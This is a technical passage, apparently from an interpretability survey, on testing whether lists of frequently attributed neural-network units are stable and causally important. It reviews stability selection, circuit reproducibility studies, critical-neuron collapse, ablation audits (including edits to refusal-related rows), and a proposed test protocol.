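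A unit that gets onto lists only by luck has at most a *q*/*p* chance of being on any one of them, which is 2% in the example. Splitting the data into two separate halves gives two independent lists, so its chance of being on both is at most 0.04%. A unit that is on 90% of all lists must be on both lists in at least 80% of splits, because it can be missing from at most 10% of the first lists and 10% of the second. If a unit is on both lists in at most 0.04% of splits on average, its chance of reaching 80% is at most 0.04% / 80%, or 0.05%. Multiplying by 1,000 units gives the formula's bound of 0.5.

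Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on data where they knew most of the right answer. They had measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes could be related to vitamin production only by chance. A standard method, tuned in the usual way, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection chose were all among the six unshuffled ones. One could test path counts similarly by shuffling most units' entries across inputs and checking whether the unshuffled units rank highest.

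For path counts, the method takes almost no extra computation. An input's path doesn't depend on which other inputs are in the sample (unless the analyst selects the paths jointly), so the analyst can extract each path once and recompute only the averages for each half-sample.

### A selection share is not a path frequency

π and path frequency are both shares between 0 and 1, but path frequency is a share of single inputs, whereas π is a share of lists that each summarise half of the dataset. A unit with a path frequency of 0.3 can be on every list if few units have a higher frequency, and one with a path frequency of 0.9 can be on none of them if more than *q* units have frequencies near 1. The theorem doesn't support putting a path size of 50 and a path frequency of 0.9 into the formula, which would give a limit of 3.1.

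The limit also rests on two assumptions. The first is that the selection method is at least as likely to select a relevant unit as an irrelevant one, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann reasonably call harmless. The second is that the irrelevant units are exchangeable, roughly meaning that they all have the same chance of being selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that this second assumption is stronger than they would like, although the limit held up well in their examples with real data.

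Plain path counts badly violate the exchangeability assumption. Suppose 20 general-purpose units are on nearly every path and have nothing to do with the failure. They will fill all 20 places on every list, and stability selection will keep all of them, even though the formula gives an upper bound of 0.5 false selections. Ranking units by a suspiciousness score instead of path frequency would help.

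Shah and Samworth's *Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids the problem by limiting the expected number of selected variables that had a low chance of selection. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that these limits need neither of the two assumptions. They suit path counts better, but they guarantee only that the list repeats. In the example, the 20 general-purpose units have a high chance of selection, so they wouldn't count as errors.

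One chooses *q* and π together. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that values of π between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give very similar results. With π = 0.9, setting *q* to √(0.8*p*) limits the expected number of false selections to one, which allows lists of 28 for 1,000 units and 89 for 10,000. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) adds that *q* should be large enough to include all the variables that matter. If 60 units out of 1,000 are vulnerable, lists of 28 can't include them all, and the units near the bottom may change from one half-sample to the next. It would then make sense to use longer lists and accept more than one expected false selection.

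### How many inputs would have to change?

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a stricter guarantee. They randomly delete a share *d* of the inputs, run a selection method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is "in" if the method selects it in more than a share τ of the runs and "out" if it is left out in more than τ of them. In between, they make no decision. With 99.9% confidence, an "in" or "out" decision will stay the same after any *r* changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one input:

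$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log d} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With the paper's main settings for image networks, τ = 0.95 and *d* = 0.6, *r* is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single image. Covering five changes with the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the inputs in each run.

The method works on units as well as connections, so it applies directly to path counts. In the image network ResNet-101, there were about half as many certified components for a class as components chosen without certification. The network correctly classified 95% of that class's images using only the certified components, compared with 83% using only those chosen without certification. But this accuracy was measured only on images of that class, so components that made the network label every image "crocodile" would score 100% for crocodiles. This may be why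 the certified components scored higher than the full network (78%).

Path counts allow a simpler, exact guarantee that takes only a subtraction and no random deletions. Replacing one input can change the difference between two units' counts by at most 2, because one unit can lose a path while the other gains one. If the 20th unit on a list has a count of 120 and the 21st has 100, replacing any nine inputs cannot change which units are in the top 20, because it narrows the gap of 20 by at most 18.

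Neither guarantee helps much in predicting the result on a new dataset, which replaces every input. If those two units appear on paths independently of each other, the difference between their counts has a standard deviation of about 10 in a sample of 200. A lead of 20 is two standard deviations, so the order could occasionally reverse in a new sample.

### Evidence from circuits

The most detailed evidence on whether such results repeat comes from research on circuits in language models. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much a connection's importance varies between inputs. They measured importance exactly in GPT-2 Small by patching each connection and recording how the output changed. The standard deviation of these scores across inputs was often close to half the mean. With a common, much faster gradient-based approximation,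 it was often larger than the mean.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that identifying a stable circuit from limited data is precarious, but the spread alone seems less alarming. Averaging over 100 independent inputs reduces the standard error to 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and to 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. The cut-off is probably the larger problem, because many connections can have nearly equal averages, and a small error is enough to move one of them across it.

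They then repeated the whole procedure on 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset. Each sample contains as many inputs as the original dataset, but inputs can repeat, so some appear several times and others not at all. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrased ones. The tasks were completing the sentences about Mary and John, choosing a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. The models were GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

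| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index, all reported cases | Mean over the five cases common to all three |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New prompts | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The last column is a fairer comparison because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb task, on which the bootstrap circuits were relatively stable. Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections at an index of 0.561, and about 60% at 0.43. The results also varied widely around the averages. GPT-2 Small had the same circuit for the verb task every time, whereas the instruction-tuned Llama model averaged only 0.33 on the task with years.

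Strangely, reusing old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But new prompts also bring sampling noise, so they should change the circuit at least as much as a bootstrap sample of the same size does. Something else may have differed between the experiments. For the base Llama model on the sentences about Mary and John, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, and the circuits from new prompts on 15%. The low bootstrap figures may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary sampling.

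### Circuits that change with the settings

Changing the method's settings could have an even larger effect than changing the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues varied how they averaged the scores and what they replaced the signals with. For the task with years, two of the resulting circuits had 28 and 10 connections, with a Jaccard index of 0.086. Both matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% and 20% of inputs.

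An index of 0.086 corresponds to three shared connections. Part of the difference is due to size, since the index couldn't have been higher than 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the whole smaller one. But size doesn't explain why seven of the smaller circuit's ten connections were absent from the larger one. For the sentences about Mary and John, two circuits with equal error shared only one connection, but both gave a different answer from the model on 69% of inputs, so they are better described as failed explanations.

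There was more agreement about which connections were candidates. Only 464 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections appeared in any of 330 circuits found with many combinations of settings, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The circuits may therefore be more useful for shortlisting connections for further testing than the low Jaccard indices suggest.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two lists of 20 units would have to share at least 18 to exceed 0.8. Two lists of seven would have to be identical, because changing one unit lowers the index to 0.75. The threshold is therefore much stricter for short lists, so it would be sensible to report the number of shared units as well.

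### A more stable estimator

Some of the instability comes from the scores themselves. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) examines a popular version of integrated gradients that moves gradually from an altered prompt to the original one. The method scores each connection by multiplying its average gradient by the total change in its activation. This score is inaccurate if the activation changes unevenly along the way.

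For example, suppose a connection adds the square of its activation to the output, and the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the move and then stays there. The output rises by 1. But the average gradient is 1.5, because the average gives the second half full weight even though the activation doesn't change there. The connection therefore scores 1.5 and would rank above one that raised the output by 1.2.

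Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, which gives the correct score of 1. They prove that when contributions simply add up, as in this example, the scores always rank connections by their actual effects. They tested the method on four language models by comparing the circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts. The circuits overlapped more than those from integrated gradients, or about as much, and reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well.

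They also made separate circuits for each sentence template, because different templates used different circuits, as in the prompt families described earlier. So pooling templates can make a list unstable in a way that a better estimator won't fix.

Better scores may matter less for path counts. The first section's version of integrated gradients for units scales all the activations in a layer evenly from zero to their real values, so every step is the same size and the two formulas give identical results. The correction matters only if the analyst changes the input gradually and lets the activations change with it.

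### What carries over to path counts

Both studies score connections and average the scores before applying a cut-off, whereas path counting applies a cut-off to each input and then counts units. The figure of 0.561 therefore doesn't estimate how well a list of units repeats. Lists of units may be more stable, as the study of word frequency suggested, and counting is less sensitive than averaging to a few extreme scores.

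But both procedures score units or connections on each input, combine the results over a limited dataset, and choose which ones to keep. Path counting applies a cut-off twice. If a unit's relevance is close to the path cut-off on most inputs, small errors in the scores can greatly change its path frequency. Resampling the inputs won't reveal this if the errors are the same each time, so the check also needs to vary α and the attribution method.

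The recommendation to report stability applies here unchanged. Once the paths have been computed, it takes seconds to draw 100 bootstrap samples from the table of paths, make a list from each, and report the average overlap between the lists and the share of lists that contain each unit.

Another option is to rank units by a cautious estimate of their mean contribution instead of the mean itself. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores a language model's neurons by the lower end of the plausible range for the mean, which moves neurons with uncertain means down the list. This is useful for small samples. But the uncertainty shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so the ranking approaches a ranking by the mean alone, and a neuron that contributes greatly on a few inputs can rise to the top again.

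### Choosing the list cut-off by intervention

Testing the ranking against chance and checking that it repeats can show which units reliably rank high, but not how far down the list the useful units go. *One Risk Down, Another Up* therefore adds interventions to its attribution ranking. The researchers try 50 cut-offs, from the top 0.1% of neurons to the top 5%. At each cut-off, they change the activations of all the selected neurons in the direction that should reduce the risky behaviour. They then measure the drop in the probability of a telltale word, such as "Sure" in response to a harmful request.

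They choose the first cut-off after which the effect levels off. More precisely, none of the next five cut-offs may increase the effect by more than 1% of its current size. Here is a made-up example, with the fall in probability given in percentage points:

| Cut-off | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 10 | 16 | 20 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 26 |

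The rule selects 0.3%, because the next five cut-offs add at most 0.2 points, which is exactly 1% of 20. Those five cut-offs end before 0.9%, where the effect jumps to 26. Such a jump could happen if several neurons can substitute for one another and the intervention works only once it includes them all. Plotting the whole curve, as the researchers also do, makes the jump easy to see.

The chosen cut-offs ranged from 0.3% to 2.2%. For one type of privacy risk, they were 0.6%, 1.3% and 0.5% in three models, or 787, 5,964 and 1,199 neurons. A fixed rule such as "the top 1%" would have included too many neurons in two of these models and too few in the third.

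The same procedure would work for a list ranked by path frequency or suspiciousness, but the intervention should resemble the failure under study. The inputs used to choose the cut-off should differ from those used to make the list and from those used to report the final effect, because the best-looking point on a noisy curve tends to perform worse on new inputs.

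## Testing whether frequent units matter causally

A list of units can pass every check in the previous section even if the network could do without those units. Bootstrap sampling tests whether the same units are selected again, and shuffling the labels tests whether their link to the failures is stronger than chance, but neither changes anything inside the network. Testing whether a unit matters requires intervening on it and measuring the result.

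### Frequency and effect

Suppose we measure how much damage it does to ablate unit *u* on each input, for example as the drop in the probability of the correct answer. The unit is on the path for some inputs and off it for the rest, so its mean effect has two parts:

$$\overline{\Delta}_u = f_u \, \Delta_u^{\text{on}} + (1 - f_u) \, \Delta_u^{\text{off}}$$

Here $\Delta_u^{\text{on}}$ is the mean damage on inputs whose path contains *u*, and $\Delta_u^{\text{off}}$ is the mean damage on the others. The equation holds for any attribution method and any cut-off. Path counting measures only $f_u$. Ranking units by frequency is guaranteed to match ranking them by mean effect if the on-path effect is the same for every unit and the off-path effect is zero. There is usually no reason to expect either condition to hold.

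Suppose off-path effects are zero. A unit on 95% of paths with an on-path effect of 0.01 has a mean effect of 0.0095. A unit on 3% of paths with an on-path effect of 0.6 has a mean effect of 0.018, almost twice as much. The rarer unit would matter more as long as its on-path effect was above 0.32. The addition heads that Ferrando and Voita found could be units of this kind, since they hardly appear on ordinary text.

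Off-path effects are often not zero. In the small network from the first section, A is on the path for x₁ only. Setting A to zero lowers the output by 4 on x₁ and by 1, 3 and 2 on the other inputs, so its mean effect is ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 2 = 2.5. Inputs whose paths leave A out account for 1.5 of this. The cut-off excluded A on those inputs because B contributed more, but A still contributed. Off-path effects matter most for rare units, because these are off the path on the most inputs. For a unit on 3% of paths, an off-path effect of 0.01 adds 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0097 to the mean effect, which is more than the frequent unit's entire mean effect.

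The formula also shows how to test a rare unit efficiently. In a random sample of 100 inputs, the unit on 3% of paths would be on the path for only about three, with a 5% chance of being on none. It's better to ablate it on 50 inputs where it is on the path and 50 where it isn't, then combine the two averages, weighted by the unit's known path frequency.

### Two units that do the same job

Ablating one unit at a time can also make an important unit look useless. Suppose the output is max(*h*₁, *h*₂), and both units have an activation of 5 on every input. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly, giving each unit 2.5. The cumulative relevance rule with α = 0.5 keeps both, because one alone doesn't exceed half of the output. Both units therefore have a path frequency of 1, but setting either one to zero leaves the output at 5. Setting both to zero lowers it to 0.

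The units don't have to be equal for this to happen. If *h*₂ is 4 instead of 5, removing *h*₁ lowers the output by 1, removing *h*₂ doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by 5. The individual effects add up to a fifth of the joint effect.

If ablating a frequent unit has no effect, the unit may be useless or it may have a substitute. Ablating every pair of units could tell us which, but a network with 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs, and pair tests can miss substitutes when more than two units can do the same job.

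### Collapse from a handful of neurons

Language models have an extreme version of this problem. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for small groups of neurons whose removal ruins a model. They added random noise 100 times to the numbers that represent a text and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. Starting from the top of the ranking, they then set neurons to zero one by one, keeping the earlier ones at zero, until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen tenfold. A perplexity of 18 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

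In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the search stopped after 3 to 45 neurons. For two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four neurons they had found:

| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
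| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

If the four neurons in the smaller model acted independently, their individual effects would multiply to give a perplexity of about 19.6 with all four masked. The measured perplexity is about 80,000 times as high. A 70-billion-parameter model failed just as abruptly. When asked for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one critical neuron masked, 46% with two and 0.0005% with all three.

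Ablating these neurons one at a time would suggest that they hardly matter. Qin and colleagues found them only because their ranking put the whole group near the top and they removed the neurons cumulatively. A path count could likewise provide a shortlist for group ablation. For each model they checked, the method found the same neurons from any text of at least about ten tokens, so a count over many texts would give each of these neurons a frequency of 1. Many other units might also have a frequency near 1, and only ablation would distinguish these neurons from the rest.

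"Collapse" covers a wide range of damage here. In Qwen2.5-32B, masking 45 neurons raised the perplexity from 7.4 to 101, which is serious but far below a million. When the researchers required a hundredfold rise for that model, the search went past 1,000 neurons without finding a set that produced one.

### Consistently activated neurons

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse*, found a similar collapse in models that describe images. Their method, Consistently Activated Neurons, gives each neuron the score

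$$I_u = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x_i)}{\partial a_u} \right|^{\beta} |a_u(x_i)|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss (its prediction error) and M is the number of images. With β = 0 the score is just the neuron's mean absolute activation, and with β = 1 it also takes the gradient into account. They scored neurons on 300 images from each of ten categories, such as dogs and trains, then masked them in order and measured the damage on 100 other images per category.

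Masking four neurons in one type of weight matrix, or five in another, was enough to make LLaVA-1.5-7B collapse. The neurons were the same for all ten categories. On pictures of dogs, masking the four raised the perplexity from 2.2 to about 14,400. Masking the same number of random neurons did almost nothing. The other model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after 1,000 to 14,400 neurons were masked, depending on the category and the type of matrix.

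This doesn't necessarily mean that InstructBLIP is much sturdier. Lu and colleagues used β = 0 for LLaVA and β = 1 for InstructBLIP, and if the neurons were ranked less well, it would take more of them to cause the same collapse. They acknowledge that the group their method finds is sufficient for collapse but may not be the smallest one.

The method averages across images, though its name suggests counting, so a few extreme images can give a neuron a high score. The better evidence of consistency is that the method found the same few neurons for all ten categories.

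The measured damage also depends on the metric. When Lu and colleagues masked the first four of LLaVA's five critical neurons, perplexity stayed about the same, but the CLIP score, which measures how well the text matches the image, fell from 31 to 21. Masking neurons in the part of the model that processes images also lowered the CLIP score without raising perplexity much, because the model wrote fluent descriptions of the wrong thing.

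The collapse may occur because later layers rely on a neuron's very large, nearly constant activation as a fixed offset. Setting that activation to zero would then disturb the model far more than anything in normal use. Replacing it with its average would show whether the model needs the neuron's variation or only its usual value.

### A causal audit of seven rankings

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They compared seven ways of ranking the same units by removing the units rated important or unimportant under each. None of the seven counts paths. The data-based rankings average scores over texts, so they are closer to mean relevance than to path frequency.

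Each unit is a row of a weight matrix and produces one number in a layer's output. Setting the row to zero makes that number zero. The researchers did not retrain the models, so any change in a model comes from the zeroed rows. They included the rows of the attention and feed-forward blocks but not those tied to individual words in the vocabulary. They tested five models, from LLaMA-3.2-1B, with about 377,000 such rows, to Gemma-3-12B, with 3.5 million.

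Three of the seven rankings use attribution. They are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients, and a consensus that averages a row's rank in those two. The other four are a random order, the average size of a row's weights, the size of its weights multiplied by the typical size of its inputs (adapted from a pruning method called Wanda), and the row's mean absolute activation.

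Each data-based ranking used 128 Wikipedia passages. The researchers then removed the lowest-ranked rows, from 5% to 90% of the total, and measured perplexity on other passages. If the ranking is good, removing these rows should do little harm. The researchers also removed the highest-ranked rows, which should do a lot of harm.

To see whether stability is a sign of quality, they made each ranking from 8 passages and compared it with the one from all 128. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, with 30% of rows removed:

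| Ranking | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 passages | Jaccard index of the 30% lists | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Accuracy on eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.934 | 139,874 | 29.9% |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.981 | 360,083 | 28.5% |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.635 | 830 | 29.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.756 | 98 | 38.3% |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 0.727 | 66 | 39.2% |
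| Random | n/a | n/a | 762,286 | 31.6% |

A ranking can be stable and still fail to identify the rows a model needs. Mean activation ranks the rows almost identically from 8 passages and from 128, but some of the rows it ranks lowest are essential to the model. A row with small activations can still have a large effect if later weights amplify them. The ranking by weight size uses no passages, so it is perfectly stable, yet removing the 30% of rows it ranked lowest gave a perplexity of about 1.05 million, worse than removing random rows.

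The advantage of attribution held in all five models:

| Model | Random | Mean activation | LRP | Integrated gradients | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 548,318 | 93,828 | 288 | 603 | 149 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 101,662 | 89,751 | 599 | 993 | 120 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 762,286 | 139,874 | 830 | 98 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2 million | 65,900 | 724 | 229 | 187 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.2 billion | 188 million | 514 | 135 | 141 |

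These perplexities were again measured after removing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows. The two smallest models had perplexities of 16.5 and 13.3 before any removal, so removing this many rows did considerable damage even with the best rankings. LRP also looks better on perplexity than on the eight tasks. LLaMA-3.1-8B did no better on those tasks without the 30% of rows that LRP ranked lowest than it did with random rows removed. The intact model scored 67.1%.

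A control makes LRP look even weaker. Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B as they had when using LRP, but chose the rows at random. Perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 with LRP's choices. In that model, LRP seems to have found layers with many dispensable rows, but its choices within those layers were no better than chance. The same control for integrated gradients gave a perplexity of 1,301, compared with 98 for the method's own ranking, so integrated gradients did pick out the right rows.

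### The top and bottom of the ranking

The failure of mean activation seems to conflict with the results for LLaVA, where the same measure led straight to the critical neurons. The explanation may be that the two studies looked at opposite ends of the ranking. Eswar and colleagues also report what happens in LLaMA-3.2-1B when only 5% of rows are missing:

| Ranking | Perplexity without the lowest 5% | Perplexity without the highest 5% |
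|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 430 | 298,000 |
| LRP | 21 | 387,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 25 | 260,000 |
| Random | 993 | 15,100 |

The most active 5% of rows include many that the model needs, and removing them does about as much damage as removing the top rows by attribution. But the least active 5% also include vital rows. Mean activation can therefore produce a useful list of critical units, but units missing from that list aren't necessarily safe to ignore. The same could easily be true of path counts, which is a good reason to test units that rarely appear on paths.

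This is also why the researchers' summary measure, the "validity gap", can mislead. It is the perplexity without the highest-ranked rows minus the perplexity without the lowest-ranked ones. The larger perplexity dominates the difference, so the gap mostly reflects how badly the more damaged model performs. In LLaMA-3.2-1B with 30% of rows removed, mean activation has a gap of 1.67 million and integrated gradients only 0.82 million, even though integrated gradients is far better at finding dispensable rows.

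### Testing for one behaviour

A unit that matters for language in general may be unrelated to a particular failure. Eswar and colleagues therefore also tested whether attribution can find the rows that affect a model's refusal of harmful requests.

For each prompt, they compare how strongly the model favours tokens that usually open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", with how strongly it favours tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They attribute this difference to the rows and look for rows that push towards compliance. Each row's score is

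$$S_u = r(I_u^{\text{harmful}}) - r(I_u^{\text{harmless}}) - \lambda \, r(I_u^{\text{language}})$$

where $I_u^{\text{harmful}}$ is the row's average push towards compliance on harmful prompts, $I_u^{\text{harmless}}$ is the same quantity on matched harmless prompts, $I_u^{\text{language}}$ is the row's importance for predicting ordinary text, and *r* turns each of these into a percentile rank within the layer. Subtracting the harmless score removes rows that promote compliance with any request. The last term, with weight λ, protects rows that the model needs for language.

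The researchers then set the top-scoring rows to zero. If those are the right rows, the model should refuse more harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. They used 64 pairs of prompts to choose the rows, and 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts to test the result. As a control, they removed equally many random rows from each layer, three times for each kind of request. These are the refusal rates for LLaMA-3.1-8B with rows chosen by LRP:

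| Kind of request | Rows removed | Refusals, chosen rows | Refusals, random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The unedited model refused 49% of the hate requests and 2% of the legal ones. Removing rows chosen by mean activation, the most stable kind of ranking, moved the refusal rate in the wrong direction. Refusals fell for every kind of request, and for hate they fell to 12%.

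The layer-matched control is useful because a method could pick the right layers but arbitrary rows within them, as LRP seems to have done in the general test. But the match is imperfect here, because the chosen rows had to score well after a penalty for importance to language and the random rows didn't. Removing 10% of rows at random raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-1B to about 11,000, and a model that damaged can hardly write a refusal. The near-zero refusal rates for medical and legal requests may therefore come from broken control models. The comparisons for hate and crime are more informative because they involve only 2% of rows. Even there, random removal cut refusals of hate requests from 49% to 27%, so a control that also matched the rows' importance to language would be more convincing.

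The edits also had side effects. On a separate set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The hate and crime edits lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. The medical and legal edits ruined the model's general abilities.

### Damage from the ablation itself

Removing many rows at once can push a network into states that never occurred in training. Those unfamiliar states may then cause the damage, making the removed rows look more important than they are. Eswar and colleagues give four answers to this objection. They compare two removals of the same size, so any general effect of removing rows should cancel out in the gap between the results. Removing random rows produces no positive gap in four of the five models. The layer-matched controls remove the same number of rows from each layer as the refusal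 edits but don't produce the refusals. And the refusal edits count as successful only if the model still answers harmless prompts and predicts text reasonably well.

The last answer is the most convincing, at least for the edits that removed few rows, because a model that was merely broken couldn't pass. The argument from subtraction is weaker because it assumes that the shock adds the same amount to both perplexities. For random rows the gap should be about zero, since the "highest" and "lowest" rows are both random, but in Gemma-3-12B it was about minus 3 billion. Perplexities of broken models are evidently too erratic to subtract, and comparing their logarithms would be safer.

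### Sufficient but not necessary

Eswar and colleagues call a ranking faithful if removing its top rows is enough to produce the expected effect and removing random rows from the same layers is not. They explicitly do not claim that the top rows are necessary. In the refusal test, LRP and integrated gradients chose largely different rows, but removing either set made the models refuse. The Jaccard index of their top 1% was only 3 to 6%, compared with 0.5% for random lists, which means they shared about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows.

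This matters for a study of vulnerability because the two claims support different actions. If removing a group of units causes a failure, the group is a weak point. But it may be one of many, in which case protecting it wouldn't stop the same failure from arising elsewhere. Showing that a network has no other weak points of the same kind would require testing units outside the list.

### Counting paths in image models

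*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest direct test of selecting units by frequency. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. For each image, the researchers trace a path made up of one neuron from each layer's feed-forward block. They then count how often each neuron appears in the paths for a class of images.

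They choose the neurons for their joint influence, which they measure with a variant of integrated gradients. It scales all the neurons on the path from zero to their real activations together:

$$\text{JAS} = \Big(\sum_{n} a_n\Big) \int_0^1 \sum_{l} \frac{\partial F(\beta a_1, \ldots, \beta a_N)}{\partial a_l} \, d\beta$$

JAS stands for joint attribution score, $a_n$ is the activation of the path's neuron in layer *n*, and *F* is the probability of the correct class. The algorithm tries every neuron in the first layer and keeps the one with the highest score. It then tries each neuron in the second layer together with the one it has already chosen, and continues this way to the last layer. This is much faster than trying every combination, but the algorithm can't revise an early choice after making later ones.

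The joint score multiplies the sum of the neurons' activations by the sum of their gradients, so it is not a share of the output. Suppose two neurons have activations *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 3, and the output is 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ = 5. Ordinary integrated gradients would give them 2 and 3, which add up to 5, but the joint score is 4 × 3 = 12. This explains how one of the models could have an average joint score of 1.0086, although a probability can't change by more than 1.

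To test the paths, Wang and colleagues set the neurons on each image's path to zero and measured the change in accuracy on ImageNet. They compared their paths with two other kinds, one made of the most active neuron in each layer and one from an earlier method called influence patterns, which follows gradients from the input through a chain of neurons.

| Model | Most active neurons | Influence patterns | Joint attribution |
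|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |

The changes are in percentage points. Each path has 12 neurons out of about 37,000, except in ViT-L-32, where it has 24 out of about 98,000, so a loss of even a few points is notable. MAE-B-16 has almost the same design as ViT-B-16 but different initial training, and it lost about eleven times as much accuracy for a path of the same length.

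Doubling the chosen neurons' activations raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points. That isn't a way to improve the models, because the algorithm requires an image's correct class to choose the neurons.

### From image paths to class frequencies

These removals test each image's path separately. To get frequencies, Wang and colleagues counted how often each neuron appeared on the paths of the 50 validation images in a class. In most layers, a few neurons appeared much more often than the rest. Classes with similar meanings had similar frequencies, which suggests that the counts reflect something about what the images contain.

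They then tested the counts on new images. For each class, they used 40 images to find the most frequent neurons in every layer, then kept only those neurons when classifying the other 10 images. Accuracy was 54.1% when they kept five neurons in each of 12 layers and set all other feed-forward neurons to zero. That is impressive for 60 of about 37,000 neurons, but there are several reasons for caution.

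The most important problem is that the choice of neurons depends on the correct class. When the network classifies a picture of a crocodile, it has only the neurons that were frequent for crocodiles. Those neurons may make it answer "crocodile" whatever the picture shows. One could check this by running pictures of other animals through the crocodile version. Keeping more than five neurons per layer made accuracy worse, which suggests that this may be happening. The drop would be strange if the extra neurons were the next most useful ones, but less strange if the top five push the network towards the right label and the others weaken that effect.

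Attribution also added little, since counting the most active neurons instead gave an accuracy of 53.2%, less than one point lower. Yet removing each image's most active neurons had almost no effect in three of the four models. Perhaps much of the accuracy comes from parts the test left intact, such as the attention blocks. Keeping five random neurons per layer would show how much the frequent ones contribute, but Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

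Finally, the test shows whether the frequent neurons are enough to keep a network working, but not whether the network fails without them, which is more relevant to vulnerability. Testing that would require removing only the frequent neurons, again on new images.

A closer test comes from *Soft Reasoning* (2025), which looks for neurons that help a language model reason correctly. It shortlists the 25% of neurons that are active most often, ranks them by how much more active they are in correct answers than in incorrect ones, and keeps the top fifth, or 5% of all neurons. Masking these lowered accuracy from 62.1% to 13.3%, while masking the same number of random neurons lowered it to 41.9%. The frequent neurons therefore matter more than average ones. But the random neurons came from the whole network and were probably active less often, so masking them changed less. Choosing the random neurons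 from the same shortlist would show whether ranking by the difference between correct and incorrect answers helped.

### A test protocol

The weaknesses of these studies suggest how to test a list of frequent units. Suppose a network has 10,000 units and the list contains 20 of them.

1. Set aside inputs that played no part in making the list or choosing its cut-offs, and use only those for testing.
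2. Choose an intervention and a measure of damage that fit the failure in question. Setting units to zero or to their average is suitable for finding out what the network needs, whereas a study of memory faults would inject faults instead.
3. Ablate each listed unit separately, on 50 inputs whose path contains it and 50 whose path doesn't (or as many as there are), and combine the two averages with the formula at the start of this section.
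4. Ablate the list in growing groups until all 20 units are gone, then restore one unit at a time while the other 19 stay off.
5. Repeat the full group ablation with 99 random groups of 20 unlisted units that have the same number of units in each layer and similar average activity.
6. Ablate a random sample of 300 rarely counted units, first separately and then in groups.
7. Measure performance on other tasks during all of these interventions.

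Restoring units one at a time can reveal substitutes with fewer tests than checking every pair. A list of 20 units takes 20 tests instead of 190. In the example with max(*h*₁, *h*₂), restoring either unit brings back the whole output. In Llama-3.2-1B, restoring any one of the four critical neurons lowers the perplexity from 1.6 million to less than 25. This method won't reveal a substitute that isn't on the list, so it helps to add units whose activations rise and fall with those of the listed ones.

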